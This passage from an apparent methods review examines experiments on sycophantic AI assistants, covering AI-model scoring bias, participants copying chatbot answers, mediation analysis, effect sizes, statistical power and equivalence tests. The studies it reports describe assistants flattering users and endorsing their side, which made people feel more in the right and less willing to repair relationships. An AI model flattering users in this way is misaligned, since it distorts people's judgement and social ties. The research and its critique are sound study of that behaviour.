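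A correction for multiple comparisons covers only the tests that researchers include in it. Naveed and Fain corrected for the number of assistant pairs and the number of outcomes, but Ibrahim and colleagues corrected only for the comparisons between assistants.

Preregistration lets readers see how many tests researchers planned. Batista and Griffiths left some registered exploratory analyses out of their paper to save space, but readers can find them in the public record. They also listed their departures from the plan, such as using a different statistical test for rule discovery and keeping partial data from participants who dropped out.

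### AI models that score answers

Researchers often use an AI model to score thousands of written answers. If the model makes random mistakes equally often in every group, real differences between groups usually look smaller. If its mistakes are more common in one group, they can create a difference or hide one.

Suppose the model scoring the number puzzle wrongly accepts one in ten guesses that are too narrow, such as "even numbers that go up by two", and that 60% of the confirming group and 20% of the random group make such guesses. These mistakes would add 6 percentage points to the confirming group's success rate and 2 to the random group's, so the harm from confirming examples would look smaller than it is. Batista and Griffiths had registered Claude Haiku 4.5 as the scorer but used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite because it was cheaper and their institution provided it. Scoring the answers with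 both models would have shown whether the choice affected the results.

Hiding each answer's group from the scorer prevents only the bias that comes from knowing the group. The model that graded the emails for Naveed and Fain wasn't told which assistant a participant had used or whether a draft was the first or the last. But OpenAI made both the grader and the assistants, so the grader may have given higher scores to the kind of revision the assistants suggested. That could exaggerate how much the emails improved with every assistant, though it would have less effect on the comparison between assistants.

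Using a model to filter participants' messages can affect an experiment's results. In the opinion study, another model checked each message before the assistant saw it and rejected bare replies such as "I agree". People may be more likely to send such replies to an agreeable assistant, so the filter may have made some groups explain their opinions more often than others. Explaining an opinion could itself make someone surer of it.

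The best check is to have people score a random sample from each group without knowing which group they are scoring. A single accuracy figure for all groups isn't enough, because the original scorer may be reliable in one group and poor in another.

### Participants who let AI answer

A participant may paste the assistant's messages into another chatbot, send back its replies, and then rate a conversation they may not have read. If one person in five in each group did this and their ratings didn't depend on the assistant, a true difference of 0.5 points between the groups would appear as 0.4. The problem is worse when the outcome is something the participant writes, since an apology written by ChatGPT is weak evidence of whether the participant feels sorry.

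A participant may have copied answers from a chatbot if long replies appear within seconds or if their polished style doesn't match the person's other answers, but neither sign is conclusive. Ibrahim and colleagues excluded people whom Prolific's automatic checker flagged as finishing "inhumanly quickly", but that wouldn't catch someone who copied slowly.

Naveed and Fain banned outside AI tools and disabled pasting in the email task. Over a quarter of participants said they used AI writing assistants daily, and participants could still retype text from a phone. Recording how people type would help, and repeating part of a study in a supervised room would be a stronger test. Researchers should also set exclusion rules in advance, because removing suspicious participants afterwards can unbalance the groups, as attrition can.

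### One model, one prompt, one panel

Researchers can easily mistake an effect of one particular prompt for an effect of sycophancy. For *Crowdsourcing Hypothesis Tests*, 15 research teams each designed their own materials to test the same five hypotheses, on topics such as moral judgement and negotiation. More than 15,000 people took part. For four of the five hypotheses, different teams' materials produced significant effects in opposite directions. The narrowest range of estimates for any hypothesis was *d* = −0.37 to 0.26.

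Recruiting more people doesn't show whether a result holds for other prompts. Suppose five reasonable prompts for a sycophantic assistant have true effects of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. A study of 10,000 people that uses only the last prompt will report an effect of about 0.4, with a confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.44. That interval is right for the prompt tested, but the average effect across the five prompts is 0.2. Researchers couldn't detect this difference from the study's data, so they need to use several prompts and models and report how much the results vary.

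Conlon and Schwardmann randomly assigned each chat to one of two models, so they could check whether the effects depended on the model. Ibrahim and colleagues ran all their experiments in early 2026 on one model, a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. Their results may apply to newer assistants, but they didn't test any.

The choice of participants raises the same question. All four of these teams recruited through Prolific, and everyone in the samples whose location they report lived in the United States. Conlon and Schwardmann's sample closely matched American adults on gender and ethnicity, but 58.7% of participants had a college degree, compared with 33.6% of American adults. If sycophancy had an effect of 0.1 on graduates and 0.3 on everyone else, the average effect would be 0.18 in the sample and 0.23 in the population.

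Reweighting the sample can correct for differences in education, but not for traits that nobody measured, such as enjoying online studies. It also can't show what would happen in countries where people have different habits of asking friends and family for support, which requires recruiting people there.

### Explanations of why an effect occurs

Once an experiment has shown an effect, researchers often try to explain it with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the effect passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the sycophantic assistant narrowed by 0.37 points the gap between people's inclination to ask those close to them and their inclination to ask AI. They report that feeling understood by the AI accounts for 59% of this narrowing.

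The calculation first estimates how much the assistant raised the feeling of being understood. It then estimates how strongly that feeling goes with a preference for AI advice among people who had the same assistant. Multiplying the two estimates gives an indirect effect of 0.22 points, and 0.22 ÷ 0.37 is 59%.

Random assignment supports only the first step, that the sycophantic assistant made people feel better understood. The researchers randomly chose who got that assistant, but not who felt understood by it. People who already liked chatbots may have felt better understood and also been keener on AI advice, without one causing the other. The invented averages below show how this can mislead.

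| Assistant | Already likes chatbots? | Feels understood | Inclination to ask AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | No | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Neutral | Yes | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Sycophantic | No | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| Sycophantic | Yes | 5.5 | 2.9 |

The sycophantic assistant makes people feel 0.5 points more understood and 0.4 points more inclined to ask AI. Among people with the same assistant, each extra point of feeling understood goes with 0.5 points more inclination. The indirect effect is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so feeling understood appears to explain 62.5% of the shift (0.25 / 0.4). But the numbers would be the same if feeling understood had no influence and the assistant changed people's inclination only by saving them effort.

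Ibrahim and colleagues also attribute 48% of the shift to how helpful people found the conversations and 34% to how good they felt. With the 59% for feeling understood, the total is 141%. The three overlap, because someone who feels understood will probably also feel better and call the conversation helpful. The 59% therefore can't be the separate contribution of feeling understood.

An experiment can test an explanation more directly. Ibrahim and colleagues considered whether social satisfaction fell because the assistant turned people against those they were in conflict with. In an additional study of 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic assistant didn't make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's view less. This counts against the explanation, though three weeks of conversations might have a different effect.

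Researchers could test the role of feeling understood by randomly assigning people to assistants that give the same verdict but differ in how carefully they reflect back what the user said. They would have to keep the replies otherwise the same, which is difficult for the same reasons that agreement is hard to isolate. A shift towards AI advice in that experiment would still be much better evidence of that role than the 59%.

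### A checklist for judging a study

- Did the researchers publicly name the main outcome and analysis before collecting data, and do they report every outcome they tested?
- What did the comparison group get, and did it answer the same questions at the same times?
- Did the researchers check that the assistants differed in agreement and not much else?
- If participants had guessed the purpose and tried to help, would they have produced this result?
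- How many people left each group, and does the result survive the worst assumption about them?
- If an AI model scored the answers, did people check its scores separately for each group?
- What stopped participants from using AI to answer?
- Does the result hold with another model, another prompt and people from another country?
- If the study explains why the effect occurred, did the researchers randomly assign the supposed cause or only measure it?

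## Comparing effect sizes and reading null results

Even sound studies can be hard to compare because one may report points on a 7-point scale, another a percentage, and another the difference between two groups of people. The effect size *d* puts these results on one scale by expressing each difference in standard deviations. It also helps show whether a study that found no effect was large enough to detect one.

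### Working out d from a published interval

When a paper leaves out the standard deviation, readers can often recover it from the confidence interval. In the live chats run by Cheng and colleagues, people with the sycophantic assistant rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right than people with the disapproving one (interval 0.81 to 1.26). A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, and the standard error depends on the standard deviation and the size of the groups:

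standard error = (1.26 − 0.81) ÷ (2 × 1.96) = 0.115

standard deviation = 0.115 ÷ √(1/400 + 1/400) = 1.62

*d* = 1.03 ÷ 1.62 = 0.63

If ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the sycophantic group would feel more in the right than a random person from the other group about 67% of the time (50% would mean no effect). For willingness to repair the relationship, the difference was −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22), which gives a standard deviation of 1.9 and a *d* of −0.26.

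These figures are approximate. They assume 400 people in each group, though a split of 350 and 450 would barely change them. They also assume the statistical model didn't adjust for other variables. If it had adjusted for traits that explain a fifth of the variation in ratings, the true standard deviation would be about 1.8 and *d* would be 0.57 instead of 0.63.

The sample size used to calculate the standard deviation also has to match the estimate. In experiment 2a, 804 people read vignettes, but the 2.07-point effect on people's sense of being in the right is for the plain tone, which only about half of them saw. Using 402 people gives a standard deviation of 1.64, close to the live chat's, and a *d* of 1.26. Using all 804 would inflate the standard deviation to 2.3 and reduce *d* to 0.89.

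### Percentages, gaps and different standard deviations

Cheng and colleagues also report that sycophancy made people feel about 62% more in the right in experiment 2a, which used vignettes, and 25% more in the live chat. The first effect is twice as large as the second in points or in *d*, but the percentages make it look two and a half times as large. This is because the baseline was lower in experiment 2a, where readers who saw disapproval averaged 3.3, than in the live chat, where the baseline was 4.2. The percentages also depend on the direction of the scale. If the researchers had numbered the same answers from 7 to 1, the 62% rise in feeling right would have been a 44% fall in feeling wrong.

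When two sides move apart, the gap between them grows by the sum of their shifts, so it grows by more than the average person moves. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, the gap between people with opposite leanings was 0.18 standard deviations wider with the more sycophantic assistant than with the default one. One side had moved by 0.10 and the other by 0.08, so the average person moved by 0.09. By contrast, the 2.68-point rise in extremity that Iyer reports for gun control is already a shift per person. It would widen the gap between supporters and opponents by about 5.4 points.

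The effect size also depends on the choice of standard deviation. The decision study divides by the standard deviation of all choices made without a chat, which includes the large difference between the two sides. The standard deviation within a side is smaller, and dividing by it would raise the effect from 0.09 to about 0.11 if the sides are equal in size.

Batista and Griffiths calculate *d* by dividing by the standard deviation of changes in confidence instead of the standard deviation of ratings. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 and people's first and last ratings correlate at 0.9, the changes have a standard deviation of only about 11. An assistant that raises confidence by 5 points then has a *d* of 0.45 by their method, compared with 0.20 when dividing by the standard deviation of ratings.

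In the three-week trial, Ibrahim and colleagues divided the effect on weekly outcomes by the spread of participants' averages over the weeks. Averaging smooths out some week-to-week fluctuation, which reduces the spread and makes *d* a little larger. Comparing effects in points alone can mislead. In this trial, a 0.37-point shift towards AI advice and a 0.19-point fall in social satisfaction had nearly the same *d* (0.19 and 0.20), because people differed about twice as much on the first measure.

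### The main effects on one scale

In the table, a positive *d* means a higher score with the assistant named first. For choices, it means a shift towards the person's initial leaning. The email figure is a rough conversion from scores adjusted for the first draft.

| Study | Outcome | Comparison | People | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, vignettes | Feeling in the right | Sycophantic and disapproving | about 400 | 1.26 |
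| Cheng and colleagues, vignettes | Willingness to repair | Sycophantic and disapproving | about 400 | −0.85 |
| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | Feeling in the right | Sycophantic and disapproving | 800 | 0.63 |
| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | Willingness to repair | Sycophantic and disapproving | 800 | −0.26 |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, one conversation | Expected effort to be understood | Sycophantic and neutral | 592 | 0.18 |
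| Ibrahim and colleagues, three weeks | Preference for AI advice | Sycophantic and neutral | about 680 | 0.19 |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, three weeks | Social satisfaction | Sycophantic and neutral | about 680 | −0.20 |
| Naveed and Fain | Email quality | Hard-sycophantic and default | about 100 | about 0.1 |
| *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* | Choices | More sycophantic and default | 1,510 | 0.09 |
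| *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* | Choices | Default and no chat | 1,510 | −0.11 |
| *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* | Choices | More sycophantic and no chat | 1,510 | −0.02 |
| Batista and Griffiths | Change in confidence | Default and random examples | about 200 | 1.92 |
| Batista and Griffiths | Change in confidence | Confirming and default | about 210 | 0.19 |

The rows for choices are the easiest to compare, because the same people took part in every condition and the standard deviation is the same. The effects also add up to the total of −0.02, since the default assistant moved people 0.11 away from their leaning and extra sycophancy moved them 0.09 back. It also makes sense to compare the two outcomes of the live chat, or the live chat with the vignettes, though the conflicts differed.

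The 0.63 for moral judgement and the 0.19 for advice-seeking come from different kinds of comparison, so their ratio doesn't show that sycophancy affects moral judgement three times as much. The 0.63 includes any effect disapproval had on the other group, while the 0.19 comes from a comparison with a neutral assistant. The 1.92 is even less comparable, since the random examples often refuted people's guesses and so lowered their confidence.

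The table omits two sets of experiments. In the debugging study by Bo and colleagues, each student used both chatbots, so the natural *d* would use the standard deviation of the within-student differences, not the standard deviation between students. Hedrih describes the results of the political experiments by Rathje and colleagues without effect sizes, and Iyer gives them in points. Converting those points to *d* would require guessing how much extremity varies between people.

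Nobody seems to have published a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of results) of how sycophancy affects users. Averaging the effect sizes in the table wouldn't be a good substitute, because the mean of 0.63 and 0.19, for example, is 0.41, which isn't the effect of replacing any particular assistant with another. A useful meta-analysis would pool studies separately for each comparison, and most comparisons still have only one or two studies.

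### How large an effect a study could have found

A nonsignificant result doesn't show that there is no effect. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, points out that a study with p = 0.30 may have been too small to detect one.

Statistical power is the chance that a study will find a significant difference if there is a true effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which requires a true effect of about 2.8 standard errors, the rule that *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of AI models as graders, also applies. An estimate becomes significant at 1.96 standard errors from zero, and the true effect has to lie another 0.84 beyond that for 80% of estimates to clear the threshold. For two equal groups, this gives:

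people per group ≈ 16 ÷ *d*²

The 16 is rounded up from 15.7, so detecting a *d* of 0.2 takes about 390 people per group. Halving the effect quadruples the number, so a *d* of 0.1 takes about 1,570. The same formula gives the smallest effect that existing studies could reliably detect, ignoring any precision gained from repeated measurements or from adjusting for a first rating.

| Study | People per group | Smallest *d* with 80% power |
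|---|---|---|
| Naveed and Fain, opinions | 50 | 0.56 |
| Batista and Griffiths | about 105 | 0.39 |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, three weeks | about 340 | 0.21 |
| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | 400 | 0.20 |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, warning labels | about 650 | 0.16 |

Naveed and Fain had about 50 people per assistant, so their opinion study would have detected a true *d* of 0.2 only about one time in six. Each person discussed three topics, which helps, but not as much as having three times as many people. If the outcomes for one person on two topics have a correlation of ρ, the group is worth:

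effective number = 50 × 3 ÷ (1 + 2ρ)

With no correlation, the effective number is 150 and the detectable *d* is 0.32. With a correlation of 0.3, they are 94 and 0.41. If people reacted identically to every topic, the extra topics would add no information and the detectable *d* would stay at 0.56. Even with no correlation, the share of discussions that changed someone's opinion rating would have had to rise from 38% to about 53% because of sycophancy for the study to detect the effect reliably. The finding of no difference therefore does not rule out effects as large as most of those in the comparison with a neutral assistant.

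The interval for the hard-sycophantic assistant's effect on final email scores, compared with the default assistant, runs from −0.11 to +0.19 points. Emails improved by 0.30 points on average, so the sycophantic assistant could still have reduced the usual improvement by more than a third.

Low power also makes significant results look too large. In the three-week trial, an estimate had to exceed about 0.15 in either direction to be significant. If the true effect were 0.1, the trial would reach significance only about a quarter of the time, and those significant estimates would average about 0.2. Both of the trial's positive results are about that size. The true effects may well be 0.2, but a repeat of the trial could easily find something smaller.

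In the same trial, sycophancy had no significant effect on how well people felt others understood them (*d* = −0.08, p = 0.295). That p-value puts the estimate 1.05 standard errors from zero, so the standard error is about 0.076 and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.23 to 0.07. The interval includes an effect as large as the significant one on social satisfaction, so this null result doesn't rule out an effect of that size.

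### Equivalence tests

To claim that an effect is negligible, researchers first have to choose upper and lower limits between which an effect would be too small to matter, ideally before they see the data. An equivalence test then checks whether the results rule out effects outside those limits. It consists of two one-sided tests, one against each limit. With a 5% error rate for each test, the result passes if the whole 90% confidence interval lies between the limits. The interval is 90% because that leaves 5% at each end.

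In their experiment on warning labels, Ibrahim and colleagues set the smallest effect of interest at *d* = 0.15 in advance. They used a somewhat stricter rule, based on the 95% interval, and considered only effects in the helpful direction because they were asking whether labels protect people. Positive values in the table are improvements, meaning that people felt less in the right or were more willing to repair the relationship.

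| Label | Outcome | *d* | 95% interval | Effect of 0.15 ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This chatbot is AI" | Feeling in the right | 0.05 | −0.06 to 0.15 | Borderline |
| Sycophancy warning | Feeling in the right | 0.08 | −0.03 to 0.19 | No |
| Warning that also mentions harms | Feeling in the right | 0.09 | −0.02 to 0.20 | No |
| "This chatbot is AI" | Willingness to repair | 0.03 | −0.08 to 0.14 | Yes |
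| Sycophancy warning | Willingness to repair | 0.06 | −0.05 to 0.17 | No |
| Warning that also mentions harms | Willingness to repair | −0.01 | −0.12 to 0.09 | Yes |

None of the six effects is significant, but only two are clearly too small to matter by the researchers' own rule. These results fit the paper's statement that labels "do not reliably reduce" sycophancy's influence, but they don't justify its stronger statement that labels do not reduce it at all.

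The same limit can also be strict for one outcome and lenient for another. In Cheng and colleagues' live chat, which used nearly the same procedure, the effects were 0.63 on feeling in the right and 0.26 on willingness to repair. An improvement of 0.15 would undo about a quarter of the first effect but more than half of the second. The interval for the sycophancy warning reaches 0.17, so the warning might have undone up to two thirds of the effect on repair.

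Batista and Griffiths used a much looser limit of half a standard deviation when they concluded that the default chatbot affected people similarly to one told to confirm their guesses. For confidence, that limit was 11.3 points, so the confirming group's confidence could have risen three times as much as the default group's 5.4 points and the difference would still have been within the limit. The observed difference was 4.1 points, with a 90% interval from about −0.7 to 8.9, so the equivalence test would have failed with a limit of 0.2 standard deviations (4.5 points).

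Half a standard deviation is even less suitable as an equivalence limit for a rare outcome such as finding the rule. The limit there was 11.9 percentage points in either direction, but the default group's success rate was only 5.9%, so no group could fall that far below it. By the same standard, all the effects in the three-week trial and the live chat's effect on willingness to repair would count as equivalent to zero.

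Instead of choosing a limit, researchers sometimes report the narrowest one their data would pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* uses such limits only to state which effects the data rule out, and calls a result inconclusive if the limit is wide. This is a sensible way to read older studies that never set a limit.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* has the firmest null result. Compared with no chat, the more sycophantic assistant changed the gap between the two sides by −0.033, with a 90% interval from about −0.09 to 0.03. This interval rules out an average push of more than about 0.02 standard deviations per person towards their first leaning, which is smaller than almost any limit a researcher would choose. But the result is an average over 30 tasks, so the assistant could still have pushed people more in a few of them.

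### Small effects and large numbers of users

Effects of about 0.2 are hard to notice in any one person, but Ibrahim and colleagues argue that they can have meaningful consequences across hundreds of millions of users. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* reports that ChatGPT alone had 900 million weekly users in February 2026.

The arithmetic behind this argument is sound. In the three-week trial, social satisfaction averaged 5.70 with the neutral assistant and 5.51 with the sycophantic one, with a standard deviation of about 0.95. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the share of people below the midpoint of 4 would rise from 3.7% to 5.6%, or about 1.9 million more dissatisfied people among 100 million users. But multiplying by 100 million also multiplies the uncertainty. The increase would be about 400,000 people if the true *d* were 0.05, and about 3.8 million if it were 0.35. If part of the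 effect came from a flaw in the study, the resulting error would be multiplied too.

The effect also has to last. Suppose each conversation shifts a belief by 0.05 standard deviations and a fraction *r* of the accumulated shift remains by the next conversation. After many conversations, the total approaches 0.05 ÷ (1 − *r*).

| Share that remains | After 1 conversation | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
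| 0% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0.05 | 0.50 | 5.00 |

A single-conversation experiment would produce the same result in all four cases. It could miss an effect that becomes large with daily use, or cause alarm about one that disappears by the next morning. The last figure, a shift of five standard deviations, is unrealistic because it wouldn't fit on most rating scales, so real effects must level off at some point.

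There is little evidence on which row is closest to the truth. In the political conversations that Kim and colleagues studied, nearly all the effects had faded after four weeks. In the three-week trial, the shift towards AI advice appeared early and persisted without growing, but participants were still using the assistant, so the trial doesn't show how much of the shift would remain after they stopped. Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether the effects would grow or level off over months or years. In the decision experiment, the default assistant narrowed the gap by 0.18 in people's first five tasks and by 0.24 in their last five, which isn't a significant change (p = 0.36). People's responsiveness to advice therefore didn't change significantly within an hour, but because every task was different, the experiment doesn't show what happens when someone discusses the same quarrel ten times.

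Other effects may also offset the harm. In the decision experiment, the default assistant gave a slanted list of arguments but still improved people's accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with right answers. Across 900 million users, this is a large benefit, so anyone who scales up small harms should also scale up small benefits. Friends can also offset an assistant's influence by telling a user that she was unfair, unless she has stopped asking them.

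Some effects cancel out when averaged across users. If a sycophantic assistant pushes supporters and opponents of gun control equally far in opposite directions, the average opinion stays the same, and a referendum might have the same result, though the two sides may find it harder to compromise. But if two flatmates quarrelling over the heating bill each ask the assistant about it, the effects don't cancel, because each becomes surer that the other should pay more.
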